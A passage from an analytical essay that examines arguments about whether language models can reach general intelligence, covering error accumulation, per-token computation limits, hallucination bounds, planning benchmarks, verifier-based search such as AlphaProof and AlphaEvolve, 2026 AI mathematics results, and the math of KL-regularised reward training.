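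The independence assumption can also overstate the models' accuracy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, even models with over 200 billion parameters. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that earlier errors on repetitive tasks lead to later ones, so accuracy falls sharply beyond a certain length.

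This effect makes sense for a network trained to continue text, because text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3's reasoning models did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They suggest that this is either because reward training optimizes a model for success instead of the most likely continuation, or because the software removes earlier reasoning from the context.

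*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured how the mismatch between training text and a model's own output affects early language models, and found that the percentage of extra errors grew almost linearly with length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation trained with log-loss need not get worse on longer tasks if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the expert exactly and the total reward at stake does not grow with length. But Rohatgi and Block (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no setting reproduces the expert exactly, next-token training can fall short of the best available setting by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. This second case is closer to real language, since no network reproduces human writers exactly, but the result is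 about imitation and doesn't cover models after reward training.

LeCun's formula also gives reason for optimism, because each tenfold cut in the error rate makes tasks about ten times as long feasible. Under his assumptions, a model with step accuracy $p$ has an even chance of finishing a task of $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% success, which under the formula implies about one error in 10,000 steps. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. On more realistic work, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people, kept growing exponentially through 2025.

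In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data well. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. He has since revised this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because agents succeed at long tasks more often than a constant rate predicts. An agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. This could happen even if agents don't repair their mistakes. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, most failures come early, and the remaining runs are mainly on tasks that suit it.

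The most extreme counterexample to the "doomed" claim uses outside software. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered a single move. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and it kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes. If the correct answer has probability $p$ and competes with one wrong answer, it wins a race to a lead of $k$ votes with probability

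$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If the model makes one error in 1,000 steps and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins at about one step in a billion. A run of a million moves without voting would almost certainly fail, while the formula gives the voting system a 99.9% chance of success. The system made no errors in the actual run. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so keeping a longer task reliable takes little extra voting per step when the steps are this small.

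However, the researchers gave the model the strategy and divided the task into steps. Voting also fails when the most common answer is wrong, and few real projects split into a million small steps that each have one right answer.

Given these replies, error accumulation gives real support to the narrow reading, because part of the problem is the base model's tendency to continue its own mistakes, which reward training reduces. It gives some support to the middle reading, because reasoning models still leave many errors unrepaired on long tasks and outside checks help, though the error rate has been falling without them. It gives no support to the wide reading, because repair and voting both work with a language model at the core.

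### Fixed computation per token

LeCun also objects that language models have a "constant number of computational steps between input and output". Nearly all of them are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A model with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of processing to predict the next token, whether the question is easy or hard.

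Suppose five cups are in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 1. The ball moves to position 2, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and returns to 1. A person follows the ball by updating its position after each swap. A network that has to answer in one pass can't use a separate layer for each swap if there are more swaps than layers.

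It could do better by combining each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement of all five cups, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps would take three rounds, 1,000 would take ten, and a million would take 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays fixed.

Complexity theory makes this precise with circuits, networks of simple logic gates. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) defines the two classes that matter here:

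- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, using gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.
- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits of simpler gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing method.

In both cases, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. Tracking five cups is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so a transformer can do it in one pass for every number of swaps only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Most theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. With four cups or fewer, a constant-depth shortcut exists. The limit also applies only when the number of swaps is unbounded, because a network with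 enough layers can track the cups through any fixed number.

Written steps remove this limit. If the model writes "2, 5, 5, 1" as it reads the swaps, each new token depends only on the previous position and the next swap, which takes very little depth. The output serves as memory, and every token brings another full pass through the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps. Together with the later results, the picture for an input of length $n$ is roughly this:

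| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, which probably excludes finding out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to $n$ | More than with no steps, including five cups with any number of swaps |
| Polynomial in $n$ | The problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
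| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can calculate |

Most of the proofs work by simulating a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any algorithm. The written tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its memory, and each new token carries out the next operation. The number of steps has to depend on the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that always writes three or five steps again has a fixed limit, so it must be able to determine when to stop. Reasoning models routinely do this.

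These results show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. In practice, models fall well short of even the one-pass limit. When Sinha and colleagues had models answer directly, none, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, could reliably do more than six additions in a turn. Its reasoning version, R1, could do more than 100. Yet adding a list of numbers is a problem in TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 failed. The experiment is good evidence that written steps help but weak evidence that the theoretical limit holds models back.

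This argument doesn't establish any of the three readings. A base model can write intermediate steps if the prompt leads it to, and the only other software it needs is the loop that samples tokens. The remaining problem is practical, because a calculation with a million written steps needs a million passes through a large network, and the record may not fit in the context window. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer likely to be intractable in practice.

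### Unavoidable false statements

LeCun's slides also claim that language models "cannot be made factual". The best argument for a claim like this is statistical. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that under certain conditions, a model that predicts well must hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, at some minimum rate, even if its training data contains no errors.

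Suppose the training data contain ten statements about birthdays. Ann's birthday appears three times, Ben's and Carla's twice each, and Dev's, Eva's and Finn's once each. The Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method from 1953, gives the probability that the next statement will be about a fact not yet seen. It equals the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here three out of ten. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the real frequencies, must therefore give about 30% of its probability to birthdays missing from its data. The model has no information about those dates, and each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements.

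*Innovation* (2026) restates the result and its assumptions, which are that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths and that the training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. A weaker version allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, up to a fixed factor. Birthdays fit these conditions well, but multiplication doesn't, because a model that has learned the rule can correctly compute products it has never seen. One form of the bound is also uninformative when the training set is too large compared with the number of unseen statements. The theorem is therefore about arbitrary facts that appear rarely, and it has little bearing on reasoning.

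A model could avoid these falsehoods by answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, extends the analysis to data that include such answers and does not count them as facts seen once. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure may match ordinary text less well, since people who write about a birthday usually know it. This is a problem for a base model, but later training can make the model more likely to abstain.

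Reward training can also make guessing worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a model that is 10% sure of a birthday expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Reward training on such a test teaches it to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing beats abstaining only when the model is more than 75% sure. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), ten fairly small open-weight models answered when they should have abstained at rates of 12.7% to 43.3%. A moderate intervention lowered the rate in all ten, including from 38.0% to 14.7% in one version of Qwen. So the tendency to guess is at least partly adjustable, though none of the ten models stopped altogether.

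A model can avoid a false answer by abstaining, but it needs more information to give the true one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the input resolves. Suppose a question has eight equally likely answers, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and the prompt narrows them down to two, which leaves 1 bit. The ceiling is then 2/3, and a larger model can't raise it. A retrieved document that settles the question raises it to 1. Some uncertainty remains whatever the model looks up, for example about which of two poems a reader will prefer. But a person with the same information faces the same ceiling, so this limit isn't specific to language models.

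Models that don't predict one token at a time also hallucinate. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that hallucinations are inevitable in any generative model with complex outputs, including diffusion models, which build up a whole output together. A protein chain of 100 amino acids has about $10^{130}$ possible sequences, too many for any training set to show which are real. AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, has produced detailed structures where none exist. Scientists can still use it because they check or qualify its outputs with what they already know about proteins. Rathkopf concludes that we should judge the reliability of the whole workflow rather than the model alone, and that a workflow can be reliable only where people already understand the subject fairly well.

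For arbitrary facts, the statistical argument strongly supports the narrow reading, because a base model that does its training task well will make some of them up. It supports the middle reading only for questions whose answers the model never learned, which the model needs a search tool or some other source to answer. A well-educated adult would have to look those up too, so needing to do so doesn't make an AI less general. The argument doesn't support the wide reading, because a language model can decide when to search and can use what it finds.

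## Planning, search and checking

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Before reasoning models arrived in late 2024, language models were bad at this, and many researchers concluded that planning would require software outside the model. Models now plan much better on their own. But the most impressive results of 2026 also used a lot of search and a program that checked the final answer, so it takes some work to tell what the model itself contributed.

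### A problem with four blocks

In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, a hand moves one block at a time. It can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it on the table or on another uncovered block. Suppose block C sits on block A, while B and D stand alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B, B on C and C on D.

It is tempting to achieve these three conditions in the order listed. To put A on B, the hand moves C to the table and then A onto B. But now A covers B, so B can't go onto C until A comes off again. Building from the bottom avoids this:

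1. Move C from A onto D.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

The first move both uncovers A and puts C in its final place. A planner has to find such interactions between steps. It could try every arrangement here, since four blocks have only 73, but ten blocks have about 59 million.

Planning programs usually read problems in PDDL, a formal language for describing what must be true before each action and what changes after it. A program such as VAL can then check whether every step of a proposed plan is legal and whether the last one reaches the goal. Checking the plan above takes three steps, however long it took to find. Showing that a plan is the shortest possible is harder, because it means ruling out every shorter one. Most planning tests for language models accept any valid plan.

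### PlanBench and its successors

*PlanBench* (2022) tests language models on problems like this one. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. Another version keeps the logic but replaces the names with unrelated words. The actions become "attack", "feast", "succumb" and "overcome", an uncovered block has the property "province", and an empty hand is "harmony". A planning program solves both versions equally well because it never uses the meaning of the names.

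Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported these results for models that saw no worked example:

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

The collapse in the last column suggested that the early models were recalling plans for familiar-looking problems. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did far better but was still unreliable. Its score fell to 37.3% when the names were random strings, and to 23.6% on 110 larger problems that used ordinary names but needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full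 plan for 54.

Some critics thought the early failures were permanent. Computer scientist Cal Newport argued in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 would never truly plan, however large, because their design is "incapable of recurrence or iteration". One of his readers replied that the models generate text in a loop, one token at a time, and later results have supported the reader's view.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from a planning competition. They were much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of over 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and VAL checked their plans only to score them. The table gives the number of problems solved:

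| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's small drop with random names is the most informative result. In four domains, its written reasoning showed that it often recognised the familiar problem despite the random names, so memory may have helped. It never recognised the other four domains, yet it still solved 134 problems there, compared with 141 under ordinary names. This is strong evidence that the model does more than retrieve old plans.

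The totals overstate Gemini's win over classical planners. Gemini won clearly in domains with repetitive action patterns but was far behind in some others. In one about planetary rovers, it solved 16 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and built the goal from there. In the four-block problem, this method would take four moves instead of three. It always gives a valid plan and takes little search, so long Blocksworld plans are less impressive than their length suggests. Each classical planner also ran on one processor core with a 30-minute limit, while the models needed clusters of specialised chips. Classical planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plan.

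### LLM-Modulo

When models could not plan alone, one response was to keep the model for ideas and let other software judge them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop of this kind:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. The system translates the plan into the format each checker needs, often with another call to the model.
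3. The checkers, or "critics", examine it. Hard critics test correctness, for example with VAL or a budget calculation. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and can themselves be language models.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model revises.

Suppose the model begins the four-block problem by moving A onto B. VAL rejects this because C is on A, and the error goes into the next prompt. A critic can report one error, list all of them or suggest part of a better plan. People help write the rules once for each domain, but they don't take part in generating or checking the plans. Any plan that passes the checks is valid as long as those rules are right.

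With VAL as the critic, the success rate in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. When the names were disguised, it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a workable plan, and a checker that rejects bad plans can't make up for that.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a model can't serve as its own hard critic. They asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. The success of GPT-5.5 in the proof-checking harness Rethlas suggests that such results don't necessarily hold for newer models.

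Some models still benefit much more than others from outside planning software. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models alone and in a PDDL pipeline on four sets of PlanBench problems. The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6% and helped GPT-5.4 a great deal. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without it.

### Repeated sampling

An even simpler design asks the same question many times and keeps an answer that passes a check. If each independent try is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries is right is

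$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer in 1,000 tries, and a more than 99.99% chance in 10,000. A perfect checker would find that answer, so the two together can be reliable even if the model alone is very unreliable.

The arithmetic changes if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it passes every right answer and also passes a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

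$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

| Generator is right | Checker wrongly passes | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1 wrong answer in 1,000 | 99.1% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 wrong answer in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 wrong answer in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 1 wrong answer in 1,000 | 0.1% |

More tries make it more likely that some answer passes the checker, but they don't make an answer that passes more likely to be right, because this formula doesn't include the number of tries. A checker that is good enough for easy problems can be nearly useless for hard ones, where right answers are rarer than the wrong answers it accepts.

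*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling with and without an automatic checker. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one try each. With 250 tries and the projects' own tests as the checker, it fixed 56%, more than the best single-try system of the time. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems in 100 tries and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when majority voting or a learned scoring model picked the answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model was producing right answers that these methods couldn't identify. More tries also don't help if the model never gets close to a right answer. The Pythia models, which may have seen too little code in training, solved no competitive programming problem in 10,000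 tries.

Software tests are imperfect checkers because they cover only some inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) ran a much larger set of tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Programs by weaker models failed the larger set more often, and some models with unlimited tries could not match a single try by GPT-4o. When the study penalized accepted wrong programs, the best number of tries was often below ten. This is because easy problems are solved within a few tries, and an accepted program for one of the remaining hard problems is more likely to be wrong.

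*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger generators' wrong answers pass fixed checks more often, presumably because they look more like right ones. Suppose a checker passes every right answer. If a weak model is right 1% of the time and 0.1% of its wrong answers pass, about 9% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a strong model is right half the time and 1% of its wrong answers pass, about 1% of its accepted answers are wrong. The strong model is still the better choice, but a developer who assumed that its wrong answers pass as rarely as the weak model's would expect only 0.1% of its accepted answers to be wrong. Developers therefore need to retest the checker whenever they change the generator.

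### Tree search and AlphaProof

Repeated sampling starts each attempt from scratch. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model picks the right one with probability 1/4 at each. A whole attempt succeeds about once in $4^{10}$, or roughly a million, attempts. If a checker could confirm each step as it came, the model would need about four tries per step, or 40 in all. Tree search is designed to avoid some of the repeated work by keeping partial solutions, extending several of them and spending less effort on those that look bad.

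The difficulty is judging a partial solution. A proof checker can reject an invalid step at once, but a valid step may still not lead to a proof. Monte Carlo tree search therefore relies on estimates, which it refines over many cycles. In each cycle, it follows the most promising branch so far, with some allowance for branches it has rarely tried, and adds a new step at the end. It then estimates how good the new position is and uses the result to update its estimates for every earlier step on the branch. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions.

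*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to mathematics in a system called AlphaProof. It replaces the board game with Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. A move is a command that turns the current goal into simpler ones, and AlphaProof wins when no goals remain. Lean determines unambiguously whether a proof succeeds, just as the rules of chess determine the result of AlphaZero's games, so the network can also learn from its own successful proofs.

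At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that they scored 28 of 42 points, in the range for a silver medal, but took much longer than the contest allows people.

### AlphaEvolve

Many problems have no single right answer, but software can still determine which of two answers is better. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses such comparisons to search for programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system then picks earlier programs from its database and has a language model propose changes to them. It runs and scores the new versions, then adds the best correct ones to the database. To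 keep the search from narrowing to one idea, it can maintain several separate populations of programs or reserve places for different kinds.

The model itself does not learn during this process, and the improvement builds up in the database instead. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the whole discovery happens while the system runs, with no training on the target problem. The programs can also be search methods. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evaluator sometimes gives an evolved program a fixed amount of time to look for a mathematical object, and scores the program by the best one it finds.

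AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works for complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 and improved on it for 14.

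A score accurate enough to guide a search may not be enough to prove the result. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite an optimisation program to lower a bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices grows with their size. During the search, the program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers then recalculated the bound in exact fractions, rounding every logarithm in the direction that could only weaken the bound, so numerical error could not have produced the improvement.

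People also do much of the work before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. An evaluator that leaves out a constraint rewards programs that violate that constraint. So some of the knowledge behind an AlphaEvolve result came from the people who wrote the evaluator.

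### The mathematics and algorithms of 2026

In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The system proved that, under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

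OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that the fluid always stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights, and passed these between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

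The generator was an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built solutions with infinite speeds by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers. The prize problem requires a smooth force. The combined force in their solutions was not smooth, and the AI supplied the step that made it so. OpenAI had started the project after hearing a rumour that others had solved a Millennium problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on related equations, has suggested that OpenAI benefited from work the two did using its models. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

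The agents did most of the search, but people decided where to concentrate it. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the staff to a bumblebee that carried information between groups. OpenAI has published no comparison with a smaller or unguided run, so it is hard to say how much of the result depended on human guidance or on the number of agents. The search was also expensive. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

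According to OpenAI, formalisation in Lean began only after the agents had their proof, so for those 88 hours they apparently had to judge for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing. Checking the proof in Lean then made the result trustworthy, which matters a lot for a proof that emerged from millions of messages.

People had a much smaller role in a result from October. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm would need at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm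 on October 16 with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof. An OpenAI model independently proved a similar result.

The Navier–Stokes proof took more than 9,000 times as many tokens as these 14 million. So a major result does not always need an enormous search, although the 14 million excludes any failed attempts at other problems.

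A proof checker such as Lean confirms only the statement it receives, and it doesn't test whether an algorithm is useful. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider found that the Lean statement for OpenAI's 3-SAT result correctly expresses a slightly weaker form of the theorem, which is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). He also calculated that the algorithm in OpenAI's paper tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is important because many other results assumed the hypothesis, but this algorithm will not solve 3-SAT problems faster in practice.

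Other searches rely on weaker checks along the way, such as numerical checks, which can quickly rule out a false idea but can't prove that an idea is true. Another Anthropic project began when an employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, wrote hundreds of small programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and arrived at a new lower bound related to the hypothesis.

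### Inside or outside the model

For problems with clear rules, models can now do much of the planning themselves. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, no outside software proposed steps or reported errors, and the best model still kept up with dedicated planners. The search now happens largely in the written reasoning, where a model can try a step, find a problem and go back. On the disguised problems, Gemini wrote much longer reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary problems and GPT-5 solved 205, an increase that Corrêa and colleagues attribute mainly to training for reasoning. These results fit the narrow reading of "not enough" well and count against using planning as evidence for the middle reading.

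On the largest problems, part of the search still happens outside the model. Ten thousand agents need software to run them, pass messages between them and control what each one sees. Even the 14 million tokens behind the 3-SAT algorithm are more than most context windows can hold, so something outside the model probably had to store or summarise earlier work. This gives the middle reading some support, though more for the need for memory and coordination than for a separate planner. These systems are also evidence against the wide reading in mathematics, since language models produced the ideas and made most of the decisions.

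Some researchers still expect the harness to make up for weak planning. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) argues for this view largely from PlanBench and other early studies. But a more elaborate harness doesn't reliably produce better plans. In the paper's own experiment, which compared two complete agent systems on 100 tasks, OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot, which has a simpler harness, completed 25%. That difference is small enough to be chance. On a subset of the tasks, OpenClaw took about three times as long as NanoBot.

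The guarantee of correctness comes from outside the language model in every case. The model can confidently present an invalid plan, whereas VAL and Lean check plans and proofs by fixed rules. But people can't guarantee their own plans either, and mathematicians have referees for the same reason. A checker makes a general AI more trustworthy, but an AI doesn't need one to count as general.

### Work without a verifier

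Most human work has no equivalent of Lean. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* states that systems like AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof can do science only in domains with evaluators. Programs can evaluate algorithms, proofs and code, but they can't determine whether a legal strategy, a history book or a plan for reforming a school is right, and informed people sometimes disagree about what "right" would mean.

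A plan can often be checked in part. Kambhampati and colleagues tested LLM-Modulo on travel planning, where GPT-3.5 Turbo met all the requirements in only 0.7% of cases with the best prompting methods. Adding automatic critics for things like the budget raised the success rate to about six times the baseline within ten rounds. The critics could confirm that a trip was affordable and its attractions varied, but not that the travellers would enjoy it. Proofs can also be checked in part. In a public statement to Quanta Magazine's readers, Buckmaster called the first proof an AI model produced for his project "the most horrendous I have ever read", although the team later had a version that passed the proof checker Lean.

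Where no program can check an answer, developers often use other language models to judge it. This helps if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the answer look more reliable than it is. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that adding judges can even make a system more likely to accept a wrong answer when most of them share the mistake.

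The remaining option is to try the plan and see what happens. That works well for a program that runs in a second, less well for a drug trial that takes years, and badly for a decision that nobody can repeat. A model can easily test ten thousand proofs in Lean, but a government can try a particular reform only once and may not know even afterwards whether the reform caused the result.

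## Learning from reward and experience

Developers can use a checker to pick the best of a model's answers, and they can also use it to train the model so that it gives passing answers more often. A base model has learned what people are likely to write, and this reward training then teaches it what gets a good result.

Suppose a puzzle has a tempting wrong answer, and only one in 100 people who discuss it online gets it right. A base model that predicts those discussions perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 1%. Its training favors this, because always giving the right answer would raise its loss. A prompt that presents the answer as an expert's might help, but only if the training text shows that experts do better. Reward training needs only a way to tell which answers are right.

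Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, thinks this difference makes language models a dead end. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that intelligence means achieving goals, and that text prediction has no "ground truth" because nothing shows whether the model's output was the right thing to do. This is a fair description of a base model. Its training does provide the correct next token, but that token is only what somebody wrote and doesn't depend on the model's output. The criticism fits reasoning models less well, since a proof checker or a test suite checks the model's own output.

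### The reward objective

A model that chases rewards alone may drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, here the base model:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward $r(y)$ of the answers $y$ that the new model $\pi$ generates. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over those answers. The divergence is zero when the new model matches the base model $\pi_0$, and it grows as the new model more often generates answers that the base model rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

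The best possible new model has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. We can rewrite the objective as $J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change the first term, and a divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

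Suppose the right answer in the puzzle earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, with $\beta=0.1$. The formula multiplies the right answer's probability of 0.01 by $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, which gives it a weight of 220.26. The wrong answers keep their combined weight of 0.99, so the right answer's new probability is 220.26/221.25, or about 99.6%. The penalty keeps it below 100%. Always giving the right answer would score 0.5395 on the objective, slightly less than the mixture's 0.5399.

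The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Probability of the right answer in the base model | Probability after ideal reward training, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% |
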